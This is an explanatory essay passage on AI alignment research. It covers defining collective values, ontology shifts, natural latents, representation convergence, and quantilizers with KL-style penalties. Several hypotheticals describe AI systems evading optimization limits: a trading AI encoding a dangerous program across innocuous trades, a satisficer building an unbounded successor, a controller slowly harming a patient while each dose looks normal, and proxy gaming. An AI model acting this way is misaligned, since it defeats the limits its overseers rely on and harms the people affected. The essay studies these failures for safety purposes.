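The post that defends QACI as a pointer also discusses whose values it would find. Its author was 60% confident that just about everyone, including Mao Zedong, would end up with nearly the same values if they became rational enough. A critic was uncomfortable even with an AI that maximized the critic's own extrapolated values, because people who are given control of the universe may come to want different things from people who live in a normal society. The critic would rather point an AI at a social process that most people could justifiably trust. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, noting that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

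If people don't converge, a definition needs a rule for combining what they want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on such rules. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
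- No single person always gets their way.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, like Francene's, although each member's are consistent.

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. CEV avoids it by also counting how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. The minority wins by 100 to 60 if each strong preference counts ten times as much as a weak one, but loses by 60 to 50 if it counts only five times as much. An exact definition needs an exact ratio, and people's choices don't reveal one, because utilities have no natural unit.

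Amartya Sen's theorem is harder to avoid. Sen proved that any rule that always respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over some private matter will rank options in a circle for some combinations of preferences. His example is a scandalous book that a prude or his less prudish friend could read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have his friend read it. The friend would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Since each decides about his own reading, "nobody" beats "the prude" and "the friend" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the friend", so every option loses to another, however strongly either man feels. A definition of collective values therefore has to give up unanimity or private choice in some cases, or disregard some preferences about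 other people's lives.

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that collective values probably needed a true name, and took these theorems to show that naive versions of the concept describe nothing. The commenter still expected good definitions of related concepts, such as democracy, to be possible. In the commenter's view, people who look for the true name of one thing usually find the true name of another, and should give it a new word because the old one carries misconceptions. A second commenter said that groups have no values until some process of compromise produces them, and that different processes produce different values.

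This seems a realistic way for the search to succeed. Cryptographers did something similar when they replaced perfect secrecy with security against efficient adversaries. They could check that the replacement still gave people what they needed from encryption. With collective values, people would need a way to agree that they want an AI to optimize the replacement.

### What are values, and do they depend on the kind of mind?

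Wentworth's more recent plan is to look for a target among an AI's own concepts, on the theory that different minds will come to share many of them. A reader of his 2025 update objected that some concepts, such as love and humor, depend on how a particular mind works. The reader's larger point was that the values people adopt as they grow smarter and reflect seem to depend on the architecture of the human mind, so an AI could know what people value today and still extend those values differently than people would.

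The reader saw two ways around this. Developers could build an AI with a humanlike mind, which is Byrnes's approach, or give it an indirect specification such as CEV. The reader doubted that an AI would form the concept of CEV without being taught it, or that anyone could direct its search toward that concept. Someone else added that a humanlike mind makes an AI more likely to have the right concepts but doesn't make those concepts easier to point to.

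The objection counts against any short, self-contained formula for human values. It is weaker against QACI, whose formula refers to what an actual human would do and so includes that person's mental architecture.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have also been asking what values are. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes learning, in which a system's behavior adapts, from learning *about* something, in which the system updates an internal picture of it. Wentworth and Lorell think that people learn about their own values in the second way, with the brain's reward signals as evidence. Like other evidence, a reward can have more than one cause. A wet sidewalk is weaker evidence of rain once someone knows that the sprinklers were on. Similarly, someone who eats ant larvae and feels disgusted may attribute this to a built-in aversion to ants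 in the mouth, and so conclude little about whether they value the dish.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* addresses what the rewards are evidence of by comparing values to an imaginary object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can discover a scratch on it and predict that a shiny spot will be there later, because the images are consistent enough for one description to cover them. Values would be real in the same sense, as whatever makes a person's rewards consistent. Under a test from the discussion of the post, a person's values have changed if two sets of values summarize their rewards better than one.

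This might be a start on a definition, because there is good mathematics for how well a description compresses data. But it doesn't avoid Byrnes's regress. Someone who became addicted to heroin would probably have a new and very regular pattern of rewards. The test might detect the change, but it couldn't determine whether an AI should serve the old values or the new ones. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that it is incomplete to identify values with either the reward people attach to outcomes or the value they expect from actions. Wentworth and Lorell would at least agree that the reward signal is not itself the values.

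How much these difficulties matter depends on how people plan to use the definition. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he does not mean aligning a superintelligence with exact human values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that people don't need to build AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He agrees that even minor flaws in the goals could be a problem in an AI that optimizes that hard, but thinks the systems people most need to make safe are less capable ones that can help with safety research.

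## Will an AI's own concepts match the terms of a definition?

Developers who choose a simpler target than human values still have to state it in some set of concepts. Suppose they want an AI to make diamonds. They give it a model of physics in which atoms are the basic objects, and define a diamond as a lattice of carbon atoms that each bond to four others. This definition is clear and involves no ethics, but it can still fail in two ways. The AI may come to describe the world in different concepts, so the definition no longer refers to anything in its model. Even if the right concept exists inside the AI, the developers have to find it among billions of numbers.

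### When the physics changes

An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world, and an ontology shift is a change in those concepts. Suppose an AI has the goal of making diamond, defined in terms of carbon atoms, and then discovers that atoms have nuclei. Its old model had one kind of carbon atom, but the new one has several, which all have six protons and differ in their number of neutrons. The goal doesn't settle whether a lattice of carbon-13 counts as diamond. Most people would probably say it does, but they would be relying on a sense of what diamonds are for, which nobody gave the AI. If the AI moves on to quantum field theory, its model may have no variable for atoms, which would leave the goal without inputs even though the AI can predict the world better than before.

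Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a formal way to deal with this. He first considers defining the goal by what the AI's sensors detect, since a new theory of physics doesn't change the sensors. He rejects this because developers care about the world, and a sensor signal is only a proxy for it. For example, an AI with a goal about camera images of diamonds could achieve it by putting photographs of diamonds in front of the camera.

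De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal into the new model. In his setting, a model has a finite number of hidden states. Tables of probabilities describe how each action changes the state and what the AI will observe in each state. He looks for a mapping φ that turns every state *s* of the new model into a probability distribution over states *t* of the old one. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is

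*U*_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*).

To find φ, he also uses a second mapping from the old model to the new one, and adjusts both mappings until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. The AI should be able to translate a state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly.

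He tested this on an AI whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end is therefore still worth 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect.

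The result would have been odder if the AI had wanted to stand one step from the left-hand end. The same mapping would assign that position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5, even though nobody decided that the middle should be worth half as much.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. It also assumes that the AI's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The method scores a match only by the models' predictions, so if two hidden states lead to the same observations whatever the AI does, it can swap them without penalty, even if one is wonderful and the other terrible.

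### Things that exist only in someone's model

People care a great deal about things they can't observe. In his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place somewhere obscure. If the pictures don't show the genocide, he will rank that world as highly as the same world without it. If they do show it, they will probably be pictures of news reports, and the AI may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

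The obvious remedy is for the AI to care about the world itself, not a person's impression of it. But people think about the world in terms of trees, cars and other people, which their minds infer from raw sense data. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. Human values take these variables as inputs, so an AI has to know what the variables refer to. The earlier dialogue about Alice's apple raised the same difficulty, because nothing in the theory tied the variable *X* to an actual apple.

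Sometimes a latent variable refers to nothing. Someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what an AI should do for that person. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the person's values may have no inputs.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't help much, because people can't work out all the consequences. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern one. Watching people's behavior doesn't reveal everything they care about either, because they may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

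In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but he thought it had a solution for at least some concepts. A tree is a pattern that occurs in many places, and an observer who examines one tree learns something about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction. Wentworth later developed mathematics to try to specify exactly which patterns are like this.

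### Natural latents

A natural latent is a variable that explains the dependence between parts of a system and that an observer can recover from any one of them. In Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, the definition has two conditions. For parts *X*₁ and *X*₂ and a latent variable Λ, they are

1. mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | Λ) = P(*x*₁ | Λ) × P(*x*₂ | Λ);
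2. redundancy: each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) are both zero, or close to it. *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

Suppose a coin lands heads 62% of the time, and someone flips it in two runs of 1,000 flips each. Anyone who knew this bias would learn nothing about the second run from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. Someone who didn't know it could estimate it from either run alone, usually to within about three percentage points. The bias, rounded to a precision that 1,000 flips can support, is therefore an approximate natural latent. It would not be one if each part were a single flip, because one flip reveals very little about the bias.

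The central theorem is that if one variable satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, the first determines the second. The first variable makes the two parts independent, so it must contain any information they share, including anything that can be recovered from each part alone. The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation is off by *a* bits and each redundancy condition by *b* bits, the first variable leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about the second.

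Wentworth and Lorell check the theorem with a coin that could equally well have any bias. This time the redundant variable is which side came up more often in the first run. Someone who sees only the second run has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that side, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side, and the actual amount is about 0.04. The winning side isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't make the runs independent. If heads wins the first run with 900 flips, the second will probably have far more heads than if heads wins with 510.

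From this they prove a result about translation. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that makes the parts independent. Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The condition is necessary because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his variable, since *X*₂ adds no information about it once he knows it, and he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone.

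This gives the diamond-making AI some protection. Two pieces of one crystal each reveal the same lattice, and apart from a few other shared properties, their details should be nearly independent. The lattice is therefore a plausible natural latent, and a later theory that explains what the pieces have in common will have to contain it in some form. But the pieces also share a ratio of carbon-12 to carbon-13. The AI can use the theorem to establish that this ratio is a real property of both pieces, but not whether it mattered to the people who asked for diamonds.

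The result also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into parts in the same way. It requires a natural latent, too, and these don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from each part and the parts are independent once that quantity is known. Most interesting cases are approximate. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's model contains the information Alice needs, not that he has her concept. If Bob's variable is *X*₁, the full record of a thousand flips, it roughly determines the coin's bias, but he may never have thought about bias.

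### Why different minds might converge

The energy of the gas in a box is the standard example of a concept that any mind should find useful, since it still helps with prediction when most other information does not. Each time two molecules collide, any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds grows by some factor, so the observer can soon predict only a general distribution of speeds. *The Plan − 2025 Update* stresses that this is a fact about the gas and would hold for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

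More precise measurements help little. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, measuring to 20 more decimal places lets an observer follow a molecule for only 20 more collisions. In ordinary air, those take about three billionths of a second.

The temperature of the gas is also a natural latent. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizable region, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region give you almost no help in predicting those of another. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to end up using natural latents, because a system with limited capacity has reason to pass on that variable and little else.

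Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea independently at MIRI, found this attractive. He thought that extra intelligence would not improve on the ordinary prediction for a gas until it allowed a perfect simulation, and that the gap between the two was huge. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are a bit like energy in this respect. But in a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Soares was unimpressed by the mathematics. He objected that a theorem meant to identify such concepts seemed to work only for infinitely many variables, while the world contains only finitely many windows.

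Natural latents largely answer this objection, because their theorems cover finite systems and include explicit error bounds. They don't answer all the objections in a longer review from the same year by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. The reviewers pointed out that the definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. For example, two particles might always be on the same side, left or right. If the variables are the two positions, each position reveals the side. Physicists might instead describe the same system by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. The center of mass still reveals the side, but the distance doesn't, so the redundancy disappears.

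Wentworth replied that there is a preferred way to divide the universe, into regions of space that mainly affect their neighbors. This seems reasonable for gases and crystals, but it's harder to see what the regions would be for a friendship or a law. One of the reviewers remained skeptical because the center of mass is an ordinary thing to talk about, yet it is not such a region.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theory is about information and leaves out how a mind stores it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input and still be useless for recovering it. In the same way, an AI's variables might determine a human concept that nobody could extract. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it.

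It was still open at the end of 2025. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists several problems that natural latents leave unsolved:

- Natural latents say which information matters at a distance, but not in what form a mind should represent it.
- They may pick out the variables in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature, but not the law that relates them.
- Nobody knows how to go back efficiently from a high-level description to a typical low-level state that fits it.
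- Technical diagrams nearly always consist of boxes and connections. If this format works for every high-level description, someone should be able to prove it.

The last item drew an objection. Methanol freezes at about −98°C, and no simple diagram explains why it isn't −96°C. One commenter suggested that people draw simple diagrams because they can't keep track of many interactions at once, and don't try to draw ones that would be too complicated. If so, simple diagrams reflect human limits more than the structure of the world, and a mind with greater capacity might use something quite different.

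Another critic, writing in February 2026, argued that even the gas is a weaker example than it looks. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists have to divide its possible states into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. Different observers could therefore arrive at different high-level descriptions. This is a fair point about entropy, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same however anyone draws the cells. The critic also thinks that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and that moving between them often requires new concepts. The case for natural latents can still hold in part, because two theories need to agree only about particular parts of the world for a concept to carry over. But the need for new concepts is a reason to doubt that every useful concept will carry over.

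### From a formula to a network

The interpretation gap is the distance between the symbols in a formal definition and the physical things or network parts they are meant to refer to. The earlier encryption example had this gap, since a proof about a model didn't protect a real device that worked differently from the model. The gap is wider for neural networks because nobody designed or labeled their parts.

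Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Suppose a network has two neurons whose activities are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Each neuron responds to both concepts, but adding the two activities and halving the result recovers "cat". Researchers can deal with this by looking for weighted combinations of neurons, called directions.

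Directions also match concepts imperfectly when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, a network might represent each concept by one of three directions 120 degrees apart. Activity along the "cat" direction is then 1 for a cat and −0.5 for either of the other concepts. If all three are present, the activities cancel, just as if none were present. The network can still work well if the three concepts rarely occur together. But an optimizer that uses one of these directions as a target may well produce combinations that were rare in training.

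Wentworth thinks researchers have picked the wrong unit, whether they study neurons or directions. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he writes "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", meaning that the right units depend on the network and what it learned from, not on what is easy to measure. He compares this to a manager who splits a project between two teams before anyone understands it. The team testing widgets decides to use a giant resonator that shakes the whole building. Under the manager's scheme, they have no reason to tell the other team, because the resonator doesn't affect the budget for office space.

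Wentworth ran into the difficulty when he tried a simplified way of finding a model of the world inside a physical system. He looked for a basic probabilistic model in equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The calculation was extremely unstable because his definition of a match left too much undetermined. He concluded that people's intuitive idea of an agent includes constraints that the formal version left out. One may be that the variables in an agent's model correspond to things around it.

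With the right units, researchers could try what Wentworth calls "retargeting the search", which means redirecting an AI's search toward one of its own concepts. The plan assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers could use the AI's own concept of a diamond instead of defining diamonds in terms of atoms. In theory, they could do this again after an ontology shift.

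The plan requires researchers to know that some structure in the network is a unit and to have a reliable description of what people mean by the concept, preferably a mathematical one, so that they can check that the two match. An AI that learned from photographs might have one concept for diamonds and another for things that look like diamonds, and ordinary examples would activate both. If researchers picked the wrong one, the search would optimize for convincing fakes. Advanced AI may also have no separate search process whose goal can be swapped. Wentworth thinks good interpretability would still be very valuable in that case.

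He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that selection, whether by evolution or by training, makes certain structures inside a system correspond to natural latents in its environment. Researchers could then match structures in a brain and a network because both would correspond to the same things in the world. The part of this theory that concerns minds is less developed, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggests that a likely foundation for it is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. One commenter objected that the basic version of singular learning theory considers every possible setting of a network, while real training makes small local improvements and so can miss solutions with no useful intermediate stages.

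### Would an AI have the concepts that alignment needs?

The examples that work best, such as temperature and crystal structure, are not the concepts people most need for alignment. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected its concepts to differ more from human ones when they concerned actions, and most of all when they were "reflective", meaning their boundaries depend on the mind using them. For example, whether something is easy to understand depends on how much effort it takes, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He considered corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

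This is related to the worry that love and humor depend on human mental architecture, and to Byrnes's argument that the ordinary idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. But it is more specific than either, because it predicts which concepts will match and which won't.

Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as humans do, but he thought the AI might still need the concept to predict people, and that developers could then use that concept. Another commenter argued similarly that a system that is good at predicting people should have some variable for what they want, and probably another for what they say they want, since both affect their behavior. Wentworth added that early uses of powerful AI could be mostly science and engineering, which involve few reflective concepts. He also suspected that corrigibility isn't reflective after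 all, for the reasons he gave about subproblems.

The reply about prediction seems right, but it works better for people's present values than for what they would want after long reflection, because a system can predict most behavior without a detailed idea of the latter. Yudkowsky separately worries that current training methods can't reliably direct an AI toward any chosen concept, even one it shares with us.

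### Evidence from existing models

Researchers have mostly tested whether models converge by comparing which items different networks represent as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They then did this for the captions with a language model and counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely share their concepts.

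The evidence now looks weaker. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with many more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, an image model called DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA agreed on 13.5% of neighbors, compared with about 1% expected by chance. With 15 million items, agreement on the nearest ten fell to 0.8%. This is still far above chance for that many items, but the models hardly ever chose the same neighbors.

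In a small collection, two models can agree because there is nothing more similar to choose. If it contains only a handful of cars, both will pair one car with another. Given millions of pictures, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement persisted when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbors with the size of the collection, to 1% of all items. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but organize the details differently. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models, by contrast, continued to agree in the larger collections.

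Some of the apparent convergence also came from how it was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for similarity that would appear even with shuffled captions. After this correction, the overall geometry of the representations showed little sign of converging as models improved, but models still increasingly agreed about which items were close neighbors. Koepke and colleagues point out that, with only about a thousand items, even close neighbors may share little more than a broad category.

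*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity between models extends beyond close neighbors. The researchers connected all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also tended to grow with capability after correction. But it shrank when the lengths had to match too, as did the overlap between close neighbors. Under their scoring rule, a shared link whose length differs by 10% counts for 0.91 on the most tolerant setting they report and for less than 0.0001 on a stricter one. On the stricter settings, more capable models had a much smaller advantage. Models' representations thus seem to match more in which things are related than in how closely they are related.

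This falls short of what a definition needs if an AI will optimize for it. A strong optimizer looks for unusual cases, and agreement about ordinary cars or diamonds is little evidence of agreement about those. However, none of these experiments tests natural latents directly. Two models can both represent a car's make and pose but weight them differently, so the car will have different neighbors in each model even though both properties can be read from either one. Captions also often omit the pose, so the language model never had the same information, whereas the theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they make the same predictions about the same things.

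Closer agreement between models would not show why they agree. The critic from February 2026 points out that nearly all the models in such tests learned from photographs and text made by people. People choose what to photograph and write about, and they design cameras to record the light that human eyes can see. The models may therefore have converged on a human view of the world rather than on the world's natural structure. That would be good news for anyone looking for human concepts in today's AI, but it would give much less assurance about an AI that learned mainly from protein simulations or its own experiments.

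## Would limiting optimization remove the need for exact definitions?

Developers who doubt that a rough definition covers unusual cases could try to improve it, or they could keep it and limit how hard the AI optimizes for it, so that the AI mostly chooses familiar options where the definition works.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best-known design of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by a proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the human, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that considers only actions a human might take.

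Suppose an assistant could answer an email in 1,000 equally likely ways. A 1% quantilizer picks at random among the ten replies with the highest scores. Each of them had a chance of 1 in 1,000 and now has a chance of 1 in 10, so no reply becomes more than a hundred times as likely as before. In general, if *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) is its probability under the quantilizer, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is never less than zero. It follows that

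Σ *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If a human would cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million, a 1% quantilizer would cause it with probability at most one in ten thousand. This holds for any catastrophe, even one that scores highest on the proxy.

No other method achieves a higher average score under the same limit. A method that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely would break the limit if that action caused all the harm. So a method can make each action at most 1/*q* times as likely, and it gets the best average score by raising the top-scoring actions that far and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

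The cap also applies to rare good plans. If a human would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, the 1% quantilizer will choose it at most one time in ten thousand. Lowering *q* also brings diminishing returns. When scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% average 3.37. So lowering *q* from 10% to 0.1% increases the possible harm a hundredfold but less than doubles the gain in score.

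MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, discusses the objection that an agent that settles for "good enough" might meet its standard by building a second AI that optimizes without limit. A quantilizer will seldom do this if people seldom do, but that protection weakens as it becomes more normal for people to delegate their work to powerful AI optimizers.

### One decision or many?

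The guarantee covers a single choice. If each decision carries an independent risk of one in ten thousand, the total risk over 10,000 decisions is 63%. For the human, whose risk is one in a million per decision, the total is 1%.

The limit on risk is weaker when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Two 1% quantilized decisions can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. If people would choose a disastrous pair one time in a million, the quantilizer could choose it up to one time in a hundred. With three decisions and an equally rare disastrous trio, the multiplier is a million, so the limit rises to 100% and no longer rules anything out.

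Taylor illustrated this with an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer happens to record each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could use its trades to spell out the code of a dangerous AI, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss.

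Designers can restore the guarantee by treating the whole sequence of decisions as one action, but this makes the system much less useful. Suppose a system makes 100 unrelated decisions with normally distributed scores. It gains an average of 2.67 standard deviations per decision if it quantilizes each one at 1%, but only 0.27 if it picks from the top 1% of whole sequences.

### A better model for research?

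Abram Demski thinks quantilizers are a better example for researchers to follow than true names. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), a post mainly about finding flaws in safety arguments, he writes that the idea of true names isn't exactly wrong, but that it "sounds like magic" and is restrictive. He wants to assume as little as possible about what a catastrophe is, because every assumption in a safety argument could be mistaken. Taylor's theorem about quantilizers assumes almost nothing about what a catastrophe is, but still gives a meaningful guarantee under conditions that people might be able to bring about.

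A quantilizer fails Wentworth's standard because its proxy stops working under enough optimization. Demski argues that quantilizer theory gives an exact definition of "too much optimization" and a way to avoid it. He proposes that researchers look for descriptions of the world that are robust enough to use in a safety plan, rather than for true names.

Limiting optimization partly moves the need for exactness to the base distribution and the measure of optimization. Developers don't have the exact distribution of human actions, so they would have to train a model to imitate people, and small errors in that model matter. Suppose that once in 10,000 tries, the model produces something no human would do. If those outputs score well on the proxy, a 1% quantilizer could produce them once in 100 tries.

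But this kind of exactness is much easier to check. A million clean tests, which provide little evidence about a system that searches a billion outcomes, provide a good deal about a quantilizer. If testers draw the million actions from the base distribution, the earlier limit of about three in a million applies to the base rate of catastrophe, so the 1% quantilizer's rate is below about three in ten thousand. Testers need to be able to recognize a catastrophe, but they don't need a formula for it. However, some catastrophes take years to show, and testers would have to judge those in advance.

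The measure of optimization is exact only after someone chooses what counts as one decision. The theory doesn't determine that, and the trading example shows that the choice can make the guarantee useless.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a further condition, which is that the base distribution's harms must be small even before its benefits are counted. People usually judge a base distribution by its overall results, which can hide large harms offset by large benefits. Suppose half of the things people ordinarily do have unnoticed benefits worth 1,000 and the other half have unnoticed harms of the same size. The average is zero, but a 50% quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half. It would respect Taylor's limit, since it only doubles the expected harm, but it would lose all the benefits that made the base distribution acceptable.

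Carey proved that quantilizers give the best guarantee on overall performance when the proxy can't understate an action's value by more than a fixed amount. If the proxy can both overstate and understate value without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. In the post *when to use quantilization*, Carey considers the second case the realistic one for fully general, autonomous tasks, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences that nobody sees. The first case may fit narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a human is enough.

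Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations that scored well on the proxy, and they beat the optimizers in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theorem's conditions. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the quantilizers were approximations trained on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but they do suggest that the guarantee is hard to carry over into practice. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people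 could build.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a softer limit. In RLHF, they usually start from a reference model π₀ and train a new model π to maximize

average proxy reward − β × *D*(π‖π₀), where *D*(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*x*) log [π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)].

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's. A larger β keeps the two models closer together.

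Limiting KL divergence resembles quantilizing, but it limits an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer limits each action separately. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the quantilizer causes it at most 0.01% of the time. A different policy with the same divergence could cause it 38% of the time.

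Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty, like plain selection, can fail completely when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Suppose the reference model's answers have an error above *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A new model copies it except that, one time in 10,000, it gives an answer with an error above a million. This adds at least 100 to the average reward. The reference model would give such an answer only once in 10¹⁸ tries, but the KL divergence is still only about 0.003 because the change affects so few answers. If the new model instead gives an answer with an error above a billion one time in ten million, the reward rises by as much and the divergence is about 700 times smaller. In both cases the model is practically no more useful than before. A 1% quantilizer could not do this, because it would give answers with errors above a million at most once in 10¹⁶ tries.

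The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for them by searching for text strings that one open reward model scored very highly. The best string they found was so improbable that a model using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13, for a reward gain of about 0.02. So this reward model did not seem vulnerable to the failure, although a stronger search might find something worse. Capping the reward also prevents the failure, but has a drawback. For example, a trading AI with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

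*Correlated Proxies* replaces the KL penalty with one that grows much faster when the new policy does something the base policy hardly ever does. It uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over what the new policy does. For a 1% quantilizer, this is 99. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations under that policy, then

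true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*.

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true value and scores are normally distributed, choosing from the top 10% guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations. For the top 1%, the bound falls to −1.9, which is too low to be useful. Unlike Carey's guarantee for quantilizers, this one holds whether the proxy overestimates or underestimates true value, but developers need a good estimate of the correlation.

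Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty itself. The usual penalty is based on the action a system takes in each situation, while theirs also accounts for how often the system ends up in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller whose proxy included the cost of insulin could give slightly less insulin each time. Each dose looked normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. This is the problem of many decisions again, and the new penalty addresses it fairly directly.

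In that simulation, the base policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands), and unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to −599. The usual KL penalty left it at −73.4, about where it started. The new penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 that came from training on the true reward. The improvement was much smaller for a chatbot, where the base model scored 16.4, the KL penalty gave 16.8 and the χ² penalty gave 16.9. The "true" reward for the chatbot was a larger reward model, which the researchers found could itself be exploited with enough optimization. For each method, they also report results at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, but developers would not have that reward to guide their choice.

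### Knowing when to stop

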